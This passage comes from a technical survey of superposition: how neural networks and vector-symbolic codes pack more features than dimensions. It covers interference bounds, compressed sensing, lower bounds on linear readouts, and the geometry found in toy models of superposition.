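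An overlap of −1/2 is large, but small overlaps can cause the same problem. In 20 dimensions, 21 vectors can point to the corners of a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle or tetrahedron. Each pair overlaps by only −0.05, and the 21 vectors add to zero. If a codebook with 2,000 dimensions contained such a group, bundling 20 of the 21 would give each of those 20 a score of 1 − 19 × 0.05 = 0.05, and a threshold of 1/2 would miss them all. Overlaps of this size would not look suspicious, since random vectors in 2,000 dimensions typically overlap by 0.022.

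Every sum of k vectors can be decoded if the pairwise overlaps are small compared with 1/k. The interference from k vectors with strength 1 is at most k times the largest overlap, which is called the coherence. Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, use this bound to show that a tied readout with a threshold of 1/2 decodes every set of up to k symbols if the coherence is below 1/(2k). Setting ε = 1/(2k) in the count above gives m ≥ 8k² ln(n²/δ) for a random code that succeeds with probability 1 − δ. For 20 symbols out of 10,000 and a 1% risk of failure, this is about 74,000 dimensions.

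### The least possible overlap

A designer might hope to avoid the factor k² by spreading the vectors more evenly than chance does. There is a limit to this. For n vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, with n greater than m, the total squared overlap satisfies

Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)² ≥ n(n − m)/m, where the sum runs over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j.

Shi and colleagues give a short proof. The matrix WᵀW has n ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to n. At most m of them are nonzero, because the vectors are m-dimensional. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared eigenvalues therefore sum to at least n²/m. This sum equals the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal shows that the squared off-diagonal entries sum to at least n²/m − n = n(n − m)/m.

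Equality holds if all m eigenvalues equal n/m, or equivalently if WWᵀ = (n/m)I, where I is the identity matrix. A set of vectors with this property is a unit-norm tight frame. It covers all directions equally, although some pairs of vectors can be closer together than others. For example, five vectors pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon form a tight frame, but neighbours overlap by 0.31 and the other pairs by −0.81.

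Dividing the total by the n(n − 1) ordered pairs gives the least possible average, and the largest squared overlap cannot be smaller than the average. This gives the Welch bound:

coherence ≥ √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))).

A code meets the bound only if it is an equiangular tight frame, meaning a tight frame whose overlaps all have the same size. The three vectors at 120° form such a frame, so they are the most even code of three vectors in the plane, and they also sum to zero.

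With n = 10,000 and m = 2,000, the Welch bound is 0.020, and random vectors have a root-mean-square overlap of 0.022. A tight frame has 20% less total squared overlap than a random code of this size, and this advantage shrinks as n/m grows. For typical sets of 20 symbols, using a tight frame would reduce the standard deviation of the interference from 0.1 to about 0.09. The gap is much larger for the worst pair, because the largest overlap among the 50 million pairs of a random code is about 0.125, six times the Welch bound.

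The same total also fixes the average squared error of a linear readout. This error can be large, and a linear probe can explain little of a feature's variance, even when the feature is easy to detect. Suppose each of the 10,000 features is active with probability 0.002, independently of the others, so that 20 are active on average. Each feature then has a variance of about 0.002. With a tight frame and a tied readout, the interference has a variance of 0.008, so the raw scores have four times the squared error of always guessing the feature's average. Shi and colleagues show that even the best linear readout of uncorrelated features with equal variance leaves at least n − m units of variance unexplained out of n, which is 80% here. For a tight frame, this best readout is the tied readout with every score multiplied by m/n, so it ranks the features in the same order. A threshold on the scores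 still identifies nearly every active feature, because the active ones score about eleven standard deviations above the rest.

### Recovering every sparse list

Compressed sensing asks more of the code than small pairwise overlaps. The matrix W has the restricted isometry property of order s, with constant δ, if

(1 − δ)|f|² ≤ |Wf|² ≤ (1 + δ)|f|²

for every list of strengths f with at most s nonzero entries. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma preserves the distances within one finite set of points. Restricted isometry preserves the lengths of all sparse lists, of which there are infinitely many.

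This rules out the collision of the three vectors. If two different lists each have at most k nonzero entries, their difference has at most 2k. Under restricted isometry of order 2k, with δ below 1, the difference cannot map to zero, so the two lists give different sums.

Random codes have the property once m is of order k log(n/k). For one chosen set of k vectors, the probability that a random W distorts the length of at least one combination of them by more than the tolerance is at most exp(ck − c′m), where c and c′ are constants that depend on δ. There are at most (en/k)ᵏ = exp(k ln(en/k)) such sets, so the probability that W fails on at least one of them is small once c′m exceeds k ln(en/k) + ck.

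The reader could in principle find f by searching for the sparsest list that produces h, but trying all the sets would take far too long. Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg and Terence Tao, and independently David Donoho, showed in 2006 that an easier search often gives the same answer. This search, called basis pursuit, picks the list f′ with Wf′ = h whose absolute strengths have the smallest sum. It is a linear programme, so it can be solved with fast algorithms. If W has the restricted isometry property of order 2k with a small enough constant (0.4 is sufficient), basis pursuit exactly recovers every list with at most k nonzero entries. The number of dimensions needed is again of order k log(n/k).

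With the three vectors at 120°, basis pursuit finds the right list in some cases and not in others. If only the first feature is active, the lists that produce h are (1 + t, t, t) for any number t. The sum of absolute strengths is |1 + t| + 2|t|, which is smallest at t = 0, so basis pursuit returns the right list. If the first two features are active, the candidates are (1 + t, 1 + t, t), and the sum is smallest at t = −1, so basis pursuit returns the wrong list, (0, 0, −1). Requiring all strengths to be at least zero corrects this. If all three features are active, basis pursuit returns (0, 0, 0) even with that requirement.

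By the usual estimate, basis pursuit needs about 2k ln(n/k) + 5k/4 dimensions to recover a set of k symbols out of n, if the set is fixed in advance and the code has normally distributed entries. For 20 symbols out of 10,000, this is about 270 dimensions, while the tied readout needed 2,000 for almost error-free results.

### One linear map for every sparse input

Each neuron in a neural network reads the previous layer by taking a weighted sum of its activations, adding a bias and applying a simple function such as a ReLU, not by solving a linear programme. Garg and colleagues therefore split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means h = Wf. Linear accessibility means that for each feature there is a probe, a fixed vector bᵢ, such that bᵢ · h is close to fᵢ. The probe need not point in the same direction as the feature.

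They ask how many dimensions it takes for the largest error to stay below ε for every list with at most k nonzero strengths between −1 and 1. A tied readout and a random code with coherence below ε/k achieve this with m of order (k² log n)/ε². Their main result is that no linear readout does much better. For a fixed ε, m must be at least of order

(k²/log k) × log(n/k).

In their proof, Garg and colleagues use the matrix of all products bᵢ · wⱼ, which has rank at most m and diagonal entries close to 1. They can't rely on finding feature directions that are too close together, because separate probes allow the directions to overlap freely.

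1. By Alon's theorem, if m is too small, any group of about n/4k features contains a pair for which one probe responds to the other feature by more than ε/k.
2. Turán's theorem, which limits how many edges a graph can have without containing a large fully connected group, turns this into a count. Interfering pairs must be so numerous that some probe responds this strongly to at least 2k other features.
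3. At least k of these responses have the same sign. If exactly those k features are active, their interference adds up to more than ε.

Adding a bias and a ReLU does not lower the requirement. Garg and colleagues prove a version of this for features that are either present or absent, where the readout only has to be positive when the feature is present. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so whenever such a readout works, a threshold on the linear score works too. This is consistent with the earlier example of two features sharing one dimension, because the ReLU there only had to do well on average, not on every input.

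The lower bound is informative mainly for large codebooks. For k = 20 and an allowed error of 1/2, its stated condition requires n to exceed 160,000. A designer who has 10,000 features and wants a guarantee for every set of 20 would do better to use orthogonal vectors, which need only 10,000 dimensions, than the 74,000 dimensions calculated above.

Linear access does not require small overlaps between feature directions, because the probes can be chosen separately from those directions. Garg and colleagues start with a nearly orthogonal code, then add a large multiple of one vector to every feature direction and a large multiple of a different vector to every probe. The feature directions are now almost parallel to each other, and each is almost orthogonal to its own probe, but the readout still works with m of order k² log n. Each probe must still have a small overlap with the other features'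 directions. If neither the directions nor the probes can be longer than 1, the overlaps between feature directions must be small again. A researcher who measures only the angles between feature directions could therefore misjudge how readable the features are.

### Typical sets and the worst set

The k² in this result is consistent with the k log n law for random bundles, because that law covers sets chosen without looking at the code. In such a set, positive and negative overlaps largely cancel, which keeps the interference near √(k/m). If someone picks the k vectors so that all the overlaps have the same sign, the interference is about k/√m, or somewhat more. Keeping the interference below a fixed threshold therefore requires m proportional to k in the first case and to k² in the second.

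With n = 10,000, m = 2,000 and k = 20, this is the difference between the typical interference of 0.1 and the worst case of 1.4 calculated earlier. There are about 4 × 10⁶¹ sets of 20 symbols. The earlier estimate of 0.003 false alarms implies that about 0.3% of them produce an error. That is about 10⁵⁹ sets, but a randomly chosen set will rarely be one of them.

The earlier bound can be stretched to cover every set. For one set, the tied readout makes an error with a probability of at most n exp(−m/8k). Multiplying by the number of sets and keeping the result below δ requires

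m ≥ 8k [ln(n/δ) + ln(number of sets)].

The logarithm of the number of sets is roughly k ln(en/k), and multiplying it by 8k gives a term in k². For the example, this gives about 25,000 dimensions, which is fewer than the coherence argument gives but still more than one per symbol.

The proof of restricted isometry also multiplies the failure probability for a single set by the number of possible sets. But m needs to grow only as k log(n/k), because that probability shrinks as exp(−c′m), whereas the tied readout's exponent is divided by k. The tied readout treats the other active vectors as noise, which grows with k. Basis pursuit looks for a list that explains the whole of h, so it fits those vectors too. Thomas and colleagues derive both laws for the tied readout. Its guarantee for every set requires k to be well below √m, a restriction they call "unappealing".

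*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* contains two results for a fixed code. They are useful for trained networks because they do not depend on a random draw. Both apply to features that are either 0 or 1 and a tied readout with a bias and a ReLU.

The result for random sets assumes that each feature is active independently with the same probability. If the code is a tight frame with coherence well below 1/log n, the readout finds exactly the active features with high probability for k up to order m/log n. The k log n law therefore does not require a random code. The theorem's constants are conservative. For 10,000 features in 2,000 dimensions and a 1% risk, it covers about ten active features if the coherence is as low as the Welch bound allows, but none if the coherence is 0.125, as in a random code of that size, even though typical sets of 20 can be read from such a code.

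The paper gives an exact test for whether the readout can handle every set of up to k features. When all directions have length 1, a code passes if, for each feature, the k largest positive overlaps and the sizes of the k − 1 largest negative overlaps add up to less than 1. Anyone who has the code can run the test by sorting each row of WᵀW, whereas the corresponding conditions in compressed sensing are hard to verify for a given matrix. Random codes with normally distributed entries pass for k of order √(m/log n), and equiangular tight frames with more than m + 1 vectors pass for k of order √m.

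One of the paper's illustrations shows the gap between the typical and the worst case. An equiangular tight frame of 50 vectors in 25 dimensions has overlaps of ±1/7, so the test guarantees correct readout for any set of up to three active features. The illustration has six active features, and the readout still finds exactly those six.

A language model could be closer to either case, depending on which features occur together. Features of real text are not active independently, so a set that would be extremely rare if features were chosen at random could be common. But in ordinary use, no one picks inputs to maximise interference. The two laws are therefore best seen as reference points for a learned code.

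### Better decoders for bundles

VSA researchers have tried decoders that use sparsity. Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues (2023) write in *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations* that Summers-Stay and colleagues first connected compressed sensing with VSAs in 2018, for decoding sets. Kleyko and colleagues compared ten decoders on sequences of symbols, using random ±1 vectors with 500 dimensions and alphabets of 5, 15 and 100 symbols.

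Decoding a sequence becomes a sparse problem if each position gets its own permuted copy of the codebook and the copies are placed side by side in one wide matrix. A sequence then corresponds to a list of zeros with a single 1 in each position's block. With an alphabet of 100, only 1% of the entries are nonzero. The decoder searches for a list that reproduces the bundle, with a penalty on the sum of the entries' absolute values. This method, the LASSO, is related to basis pursuit but tolerates some mismatch between the reconstruction and the bundle.

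Other decoders cancel interference step by step. They read all the symbols with the tied readout, subtract every decoded vector except one from the bundle, and read the remaining symbol again. This helps as long as most of the first readings are correct. Past a critical number of errors, the subtraction adds more noise than it removes, and accuracy drops sharply. Kleyko and colleagues make this drop less sharp by first subtracting the symbol decoded with the most confidence, keeping that result fixed, and repeating the procedure with the rest. Their best decoders combine this method with the LASSO.

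| Alphabet | Best earlier decoder (bits per dimension) | Best hybrid decoder (bits per dimension) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | 1.40 | 17% |
| 15 | 0.85 | 1.34 | 58% |
| 100 | 0.60 | 1.26 | 110% |

The earlier records, set by Hersche and colleagues in 2021, already used more than the plain tied readout, so the table understates the gain from better decoding over that readout. With a codebook of 100 symbols, the hybrid decoder extracts 1.26 bits per dimension, about two and a half to three times the tied readout's 0.4 to 0.5. This is equivalent to about 95 error-free symbols in 500 dimensions. With the tied readout, the same 500 dimensions could hold only about 15 symbols, each with a 1% error rate.

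A better linear map helps much less. When Kleyko and colleagues corrected the scores for the expected correlations between the vectors, the information rate rose substantially for the alphabet of 5, but the improvement faded for larger alphabets. This fits the result that the best linear correction for a tight frame only rescales the scores, since a random code is nearly a tight frame when the vectors far outnumber the dimensions.

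The hybrid decoders need several orders of magnitude more operations than the tied readout, and they depend on the bundle being an accurate plain sum. With a lot of added noise, or with the entries clipped to −1, 0 and 1, the simple readouts did as well as the hybrid decoders or better. In the noise experiments with small alphabets, the tied readout was the first to do better than guessing as the noise decreased. The extra capacity is therefore available only to a decoder with a clean sum, the full codebook and time to iterate, and a single layer of a network has at most the clean sum.

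The widths below are for n features or symbols, of which k are active. "Order" leaves out constants, and δ is the allowed probability of failure.

| Readout | Input condition | Error criterion | Width (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pairs of directions only) | No sums | Every overlap below ε | Order (log n)/ε² is enough |
| Tied with threshold, random code | One set of k, fixed before the draw | All n symbols judged correctly, with probability 1 − δ | 8k ln(n/δ) is enough |
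| Tied with bias and ReLU, low-coherence tight frame | Independent random features, k active on average | Exactly the active features found, with high probability | Order k log n is enough |
| Tied with threshold, random code | Every set of up to k | All n symbols judged correctly | Order k² log n is enough |
| Any fixed linear map | Every list with up to k strengths between −1 and 1 | Every strength within a fixed ε | Order k² log n is enough; order (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary for large n |
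| Any fixed linear map | Uncorrelated features with equal variance, sparse or not | Average squared error | A share of at least 1 − m/n of the variance stays unexplained |
| Basis pursuit, random code | Every list with up to k nonzero strengths | Exact recovery | Order k log(n/k) is enough |

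## How does a trained toy model fit more features than dimensions?

The guarantees so far mostly apply to codes that a designer chooses. *Toy Models of Superposition* examines the codes that training produces in networks small enough to inspect completely.

### The experiment

The toy model compresses n feature strengths into m dimensions and then reconstructs them. Each synthetic strength fᵢ is zero with probability S and is otherwise drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. We write p = 1 − S for the probability that a feature is active. In most of the experiments, features are active independently and share the same p.

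The model computes h = Wf and then the reconstruction

f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWf + b).

This is the tied readout with a learned bias for each feature, followed by a ReLU. Gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the parameters in whatever direction lowers the error, adjusts W and b to minimise the average of

L = Σ Iᵢ (fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)².

The weight Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, which reflects that some features help a real network with its task more than others do. Training can change the lengths of the directions, which a VSA designer fixes. If wᵢ has a length of about 1, the model represents feature i, and if wᵢ shrinks to zero, the model has dropped it.

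| Features (n) | Dimensions (m) | Importance | What the experiment varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | Unequal | Sparsity |
| 20 | 5 | 0.7ⁱ for feature i | Sparsity |
| 80 | 20 | 0.9ⁱ for feature i | Sparsity |
| 2 | 1 | 1 for the first, 0.1 to 10 for the second | Sparsity and importance |
| 3 | 2 | Varies for the third | Sparsity and importance |
| 400 | 30 | Equal | Sparsity |

For comparison, Elhage and colleagues also train a linear version of the model, without the ReLU. At every level of sparsity, the linear model represents the m most important features along perpendicular directions and drops the rest.

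### What the ReLU changes

The loss of the linear model shows why it never benefits from extra features. Adapting a result by Saxe and colleagues, Elhage and colleagues write it, for normally distributed strengths, as roughly

Σ Iᵢ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ (wⱼ · wᵢ)², where the second sum runs over all pairs with i ≠ j.

The first sum falls as the model represents more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. For two equally important features in one dimension, with W = [a, c], the loss is 2 − 2s + s², where s = a² + c². Its minimum is 1, at s = 1. Storing one feature and dropping the other already reaches this minimum, so spreading the dimension over both features doesn't lower the loss further.

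With a ReLU, the sign of an overlap matters. If only feature i is active, with strength 1, the output for another feature j is ReLU(wⱼ · wᵢ + bⱼ). Negative overlaps then cause no error, as with the three vectors at 120°, and a negative bias also prevents errors from small positive overlaps.

This applies directly only to inputs with one active feature, but when features are sparse, most inputs with any active features have just one. With five features and p = 0.05, about 20% of inputs have exactly one active feature and about 2% have more than one. As p falls further, the loss depends almost entirely on how the model handles inputs with one active feature.

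### From dedicated dimensions to a pentagon

In the model with five features and two dimensions, the feature directions go through three arrangements as sparsity rises. If the features are always active, the model represents only the two most important ones, in perpendicular directions. At 80% sparsity, it represents the four most important features as two antipodal pairs, with the directions in each pair exactly opposite. At 90%, it represents all five features, and their directions point to the corners of a pentagon.

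The model with 20 features and five dimensions behaves similarly. With dense features, it matches the linear model. For each dropped feature, it learns a positive bias equal to the feature's average strength, which is the best constant guess. As sparsity rises, the less important features begin to share dimensions, at first in antipodal pairs, while the most important ones each still have their own dimension. Eventually all the features share dimensions, and the biases turn negative. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* notes that several later studies of toy models found a similar small negative bias for all features.

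Without the negative bias, the pentagon has only slightly lower expected error than two antipodal pairs when all five features are equally important and one is active. In a pentagon with directions of length 1, the active feature's two neighbours overlap with it by 0.31 and produce false outputs, while the ReLU sets the other two outputs to zero. The expected squared error is 2 × 0.31²/3, or about 0.064. Two antipodal pairs drop the fifth feature and make an error only when it is active, so their expected squared error is 1/5 × 1/3, or about 0.067.

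A bias of −0.25 reduces the pentagon's false outputs, and lengthening its directions so that |wᵢ|² = 1.3 offsets the bias for the active feature. With both changes, a neighbour produces a false output only if the active feature's strength exceeds 0.62, and the expected error drops to about 0.016. However, the readout is zero for strengths below 0.19.

When more than one feature is active, however, the pentagon does worse, because each feature interferes with all four others, while a feature in an antipodal pair interferes only with its partner. At 80% sparsity, 26% of inputs have two or more active features out of five, compared with 8% at 90% sparsity. This is consistent with the pentagon appearing at higher sparsity than the antipodal pairs.

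Elhage and colleagues also varied the frequency of one feature in a pentagon whose features all started with p = 0.05. The other four directions moved away from it when it became more frequent and closer to it when it became rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, two antipodal pairs that left out the rare feature had a lower loss than the pentagon. Gradient descent has trouble moving from one arrangement to the other, so a single training run often ends in the worse one. Elhage and colleagues therefore fitted each model several times and reported the solution with the lowest loss.

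### Two features in one dimension

In the earlier example of two features sharing one dimension, let W = [1, −1], so that h = f₁ − f₂, and read the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). Shi and colleagues analyse this code for features that are 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

1. If neither or only one of the features is active, both readouts are exact.
2. If both are active, which happens with probability p², they cancel. The readout reports both as absent, so each has a squared error of 1.
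3. Each feature therefore has an average squared error of p² and a variance of p(1 − p). The readout explains a share of 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance.

A linear readout cannot do this. The variance of h is 2p(1 − p), and each feature contributes half of it, so the squared correlation between h and either feature is 1/2 for every p.

| Activation probability (p) | Variance explained, ReLU readout | Variance explained, best linear readout |
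|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

Instead of sharing the dimension, the model can store f₁ exactly and always output zero for f₂. This has a total error of p, while the antipodal pair has a total error of 2p², so the pair is better if p is below 1/2. The threshold depends on what else the model can adjust. If the bias sets the output for f₂ to its average, p, the error of storing only f₁ falls to p(1 − p) and the threshold moves to 1/3. But the antipodal pair can also use a small positive bias, since both features might be active when h is zero. With the best bias and lengths for the pair, the threshold returns to 1/2.

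In the toy model, strengths vary between 0 and 1 and the two features can differ in importance. Elhage and colleagues compare three codes: [1, 0], which drops the second feature, [0, 1], which drops the first, and [1, −1]. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second have importance I, with I no greater than 1. Dropping the second feature and reporting its average strength costs I(p/3 − p²/4). The antipodal pair makes errors only if both features are active, and each readout is then off by the smaller of the two strengths, which has a mean square of 1/6. Its loss is (1 + I)p²/6. The pair is better if

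p < 4I/(2 + 5I).

Equally important features should therefore share the dimension if p is below 0.57. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, they should share it only if p is below 0.16. So a feature can end up without a direction because it is too common or because it matters too little.

At the boundary, the two codes have equal loss, but the second feature's weight is 0 in one and −1 in the other. The best code therefore changes abruptly as p falls smoothly. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change and found similar boundaries in trained models. They trained ten models at each combination of sparsity and importance, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest.

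In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind derived the exact expected loss for this case, leaving out the bias. He found that the best weights change smoothly from one code to another in part of the diagram, which explains why some of the boundary looks blurred in the plots. He also found a fourth solution, with both weights near 1/√2, for features that are important and often active. In this solution, each readout is the average of the two features' strengths. If both features are always active, the total error is 1/12, compared with 1/3 for the antipodal pair. Elhage and colleagues replied that they had not realised this solution could occur without correlated features.

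### Fractions of a dimension

To describe larger codes, Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of a feature as

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a dimensionality of 1. If other features overlap with it, the denominator grows and the fraction shrinks. For directions of length 1, the numerator is 1, and the denominator is 1 plus the squared overlaps:

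- In an antipodal pair, the overlap is −1, so D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.
- In a triangle, the two overlaps are −1/2, so D = 1/(1 + 2 × 0.25) = 2/3.
- In a pentagon, two overlaps are 0.309 and two are −0.809, so D = 1/(1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655) = 2/5.

In each case, the dimensionalities add up to the number of dimensions that the shape occupies. For instance, the five corners of the pentagon have a dimensionality of 2/5 each, for a total of 2. The total can be less than this for other arrangements, but never more. Two directions in a plane at an angle of 60° have a dimensionality of 0.8 each, for a total of only 1.6.

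*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proves this limit using the m × m matrix F = WWᵀ. We assume that the directions span all m dimensions, so F has an inverse.

1. The sum of (wᵢ · wⱼ)² over all j equals wᵢᵀFwᵢ, so Dᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴/(wᵢᵀFwᵢ).
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |wᵢ|⁴ is at most (wᵢᵀFwᵢ)(wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ). Hence Dᵢ is at most wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ.
3. Adding up wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ over all features gives the trace of F⁻¹F, which is the m × m identity matrix. The sum is therefore m.

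If the directions span fewer dimensions, the same argument applies within the space they span, and the limit is even lower.

Elhage and colleagues measured these fractions in models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They first divided m by the sum of all squared lengths, which is roughly the number of dimensions per represented feature. As sparsity rose, this ratio did not fall steadily but stayed near 1 and then near 1/2 over wide ranges. At 1/2, the features form antipodal pairs, so the 30 dimensions hold about 60 of the 400 features. The dimensionalities of individual features clustered at further values:

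| Dimensionality | Arrangement | Features | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 |
| 2/3 | Triangle | 3 | 2 |
| 1/2 | Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 |
| 2/5 | Pentagon | 5 | 2 |
| 3/8 | Square antiprism | 8 | 3 |
| 0 | Dropped feature | – | – |

A square antiprism is a cube with one face twisted by 45°. It is also the solution for eight points in the Thomson problem, the problem of arranging electrons on a sphere to minimise their mutual repulsion. Training the toy model is a similar problem when the represented features have length 1, the biases are zero and only one feature is active at a time. Minimising the loss then means placing points on a sphere to minimise a penalty for positive overlaps.

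All these shapes are small, although the space has 30 dimensions, because the code splits into groups that occupy perpendicular subspaces. For example, five features in three dimensions could form a triangular bipyramid, which is a triangle with one point above it and one below. Elhage and colleagues found features with dimensionalities of 2/3 and 1/2, rather than the 3/5 each would have if all five shared the space equally, because the triangle and the pair of points are perpendicular and do not interfere. This splitting limits how many features can interfere with each one.

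Individual features also jump between these values during training. In a model whose features all ended up in antipodal pairs, Elhage and colleagues saw the dimensionalities of some features change suddenly and swap places, and the loss dropped each time.

### Scherlis and colleagues on when sharing pays

The results so far don't show whether features share dimensions because they are sparse or because of some related property. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), by Scherlis and colleagues at Redwood Research, answers this question for a toy model with a quadratic objective, which is simple enough to analyse exactly. The paper treats the m dimensions as a limited total to divide among the features. It calls each feature's share its capacity, which according to Shi and colleagues is the same quantity as dimensionality.

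When capacity is divided optimally, adding a little more to any feature that has a fraction of a dimension reduces the loss by the same amount. Otherwise, moving capacity from one such feature to another would lower the total loss. The most important features get a full dimension and the least important get nothing. Whether any features in between get a fraction depends on their kurtosis, E[f⁴]/E[f²]², which measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. The features in this model have mean zero and variance one. If their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution, features in an intermediate range of importance get a fraction of a dimension, and if it is below 3, every feature gets a whole dimension or none.

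Sparsity raises kurtosis. A feature that is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1 has a kurtosis of 9/(5p), which exceeds the threshold of 3 when p is below 0.6. Rescaling the feature to variance one does not change its kurtosis. A feature can also pass the threshold without being sparse. A Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, has a kurtosis of 6 even though its values are almost never exactly zero. So in this model, heavy tails make sharing worthwhile, and sparsity is one way to get them.

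The threshold of 3 applies to the quadratic objective with this model's independent, centred features. It doesn't apply directly to the ReLU model, whose features are never negative. Shi and colleagues also report that the quadratic model can favour one large group of overlapping features where the ReLU model forms many small geometric shapes.

### Deriving the shapes from the spectrum

Ivanov and colleagues trained the ReLU model 3,200 times with 1,024 equally important features, 16 to 512 dimensions, and sparsity from 0 to 0.99. In every run, the dimensionalities added up to about m, the highest possible total.

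Their main theorem assumes that the total is exactly m. The inequality in the second step of the proof above must then be an equality for every feature, which requires each feature direction wᵢ to be an eigenvector of F, with Fwᵢ = λwᵢ for some number λ. Eigenvectors of F with different eigenvalues are perpendicular, so the features fall into groups that do not interfere with each other. Within each group, the directions form a tight frame, and the dimensionality of a feature is |wᵢ|²/λ.

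For example, a triangle in one plane and an antipodal pair perpendicular to it span three dimensions. F has the eigenvalue 3/2 in the plane of the triangle and 2 along the pair. If the directions have length 1, each feature's dimensionality is 1 divided by the corresponding eigenvalue, which is 2/3 for features in the triangle and 1/2 for those in the pair.

The theorem explains why the fractions are so regular and why the code splits into perpendicular groups, but it does not determine the shapes by itself. Thirty perpendicular antipodal pairs all have the eigenvalue 2, so under the theorem they count as a single tight frame of 60 features in 30 dimensions, and many other frames meet the same condition. Ivanov and colleagues can use eigenvalues and eigenspaces to identify a group with one more feature than dimensions as a simplex. They classify other groups by comparing the eigenspaces of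 WᵀW with those of known symmetric arrangements. This identifies a shape after training but does not predict which one will form. The preference for antipodal pairs over other frames must come from the ReLU, which keeps negative overlaps from adding much to the loss.

The assumption that the total reaches its limit also rests on observation, and Ivanov and colleagues have verified it only in toy models. At high sparsity, the total falls slightly short and some features spread over several eigenspaces. A nearly full total is not always informative, because by a rough estimate 1,024 random directions would reach about 98% of the limit in 16 dimensions, though only about two thirds of it in 512. Ivanov and colleagues hypothesise that the tight frames are stable under gradient descent.

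### Replications and doubts about the geometry

Several groups reproduced the results before or soon after publication. Kshitij Sachan reported that Redwood Research had replicated all the plots on sparsity and phase changes, and the plot for 400 equal features. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI obtained similar plots of the clustered dimensionalities and the jumps during training, with "very little fuss". McGrath, Spencer Becker-Kahn and Marius Hobbhahn each repeated parts of the work independently. The findings are therefore unlikely to come from a bug in one implementation.

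But all of these groups studied much the same toy model. Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably at least partly a peculiarity of their set-up. They expected features in superposition in real networks to vary in importance and frequency, and they had no comprehensive theory of that case. Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, two of the co-authors, later observed that even in the toy model the shapes become cleaner when more features compete for the same dimensions and when training lasts longer.

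Results from modified set-ups support some of this caution. Redwood's phase diagrams looked quite different with activation functions other than the ReLU. Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer gave a modified toy model enough neurons to avoid polysemanticity, and found a way to initialise and train it so that each neuron responded to a single feature. This did not appear to reduce performance, at least in some limits.

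## Where do toy models and random-vector theory agree?

Random-vector theory can predict much of what trained models do, because many of its results depend only on the average overlap between directions. Training can hardly change that average once features greatly outnumber dimensions. Small toy models do differ from random vectors in how they arrange their feature directions, forming pentagons and antipodal pairs that a random draw would almost never produce.

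### The average overlap and the largest overlap

Random unit vectors have an average squared overlap of 1/m, while the derivation of the Welch bound gave a least possible average of (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). The ratio of the two is

random average / best possible average = (n − 1)/(n − m).

For 100 dimensions, this gives the following values.

| Vectors (n) | Random average / best average | Lower limit on the largest overlap | Largest overlap in a random code |
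|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.99 | 0.07 | about 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 1.11 | 0.09 | about 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 1.01 | 0.10 | about 0.52 |

In 100 dimensions, training could cut the average squared overlap of a random code by half for 200 vectors, a tenth for 1,000, and a hundredth for 10,000. Perfect training would produce a tight frame, which for 1,000 vectors needs 91 dimensions to match the average squared overlap of a random code in 100.

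The largest overlap in a random code, by contrast, grows slowly with n. *Random Superposition* (Edmonds, 2024), a mathematician's rough note that replaces the toy model's learned directions with random ones, bounds it by √(4 ln n/m). In the table, the largest overlap is about five times the lower limit, so an optimiser has a lot of room to reduce it. However, no code reaches the limit in the last row, because a real equiangular tight frame has at most m(m + 1)/2 vectors, or 5,050 in 100 dimensions.

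Codes with similar average squared overlaps can also differ greatly in their individual overlaps. The toy model that stored about 60 features as antipodal pairs in 30 dimensions has an average squared overlap of 1/59, the minimum for those numbers, but its largest overlap has size 1, the worst possible. A random code comes close to the minimum average without any training if there are many more features than dimensions. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) states this result in its title, and the result matters for interpreting the average overlaps of released sparse-autoencoder dictionaries.

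### Loss that falls in proportion to 1/m

If interference comes from squared overlaps of about 1/m, the error of a model that stores all its features should fall in proportion to 1/m as the model gets wider. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) tested this with the toy model in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They used 1,000 features, 10 to 100 dimensions and an average of one active feature per input. Active features had strengths between 0 and 2. All features were equally important, and feature i was active with a probability proportional to 1/i^α, where α ranged from 0 (equal frequencies) to 2 (very unequal ones).

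Liu and colleagues controlled how many features the model stored by changing the weight decay, a term in training that normally shrinks all the weights a little at every step. With strong decay, only about m features kept a direction and the other directions shrank to zero, which they call weak superposition. With slight decay, or with negative values that pulled the length of every direction towards 1, nearly all the features kept a direction. They call this strong superposition.

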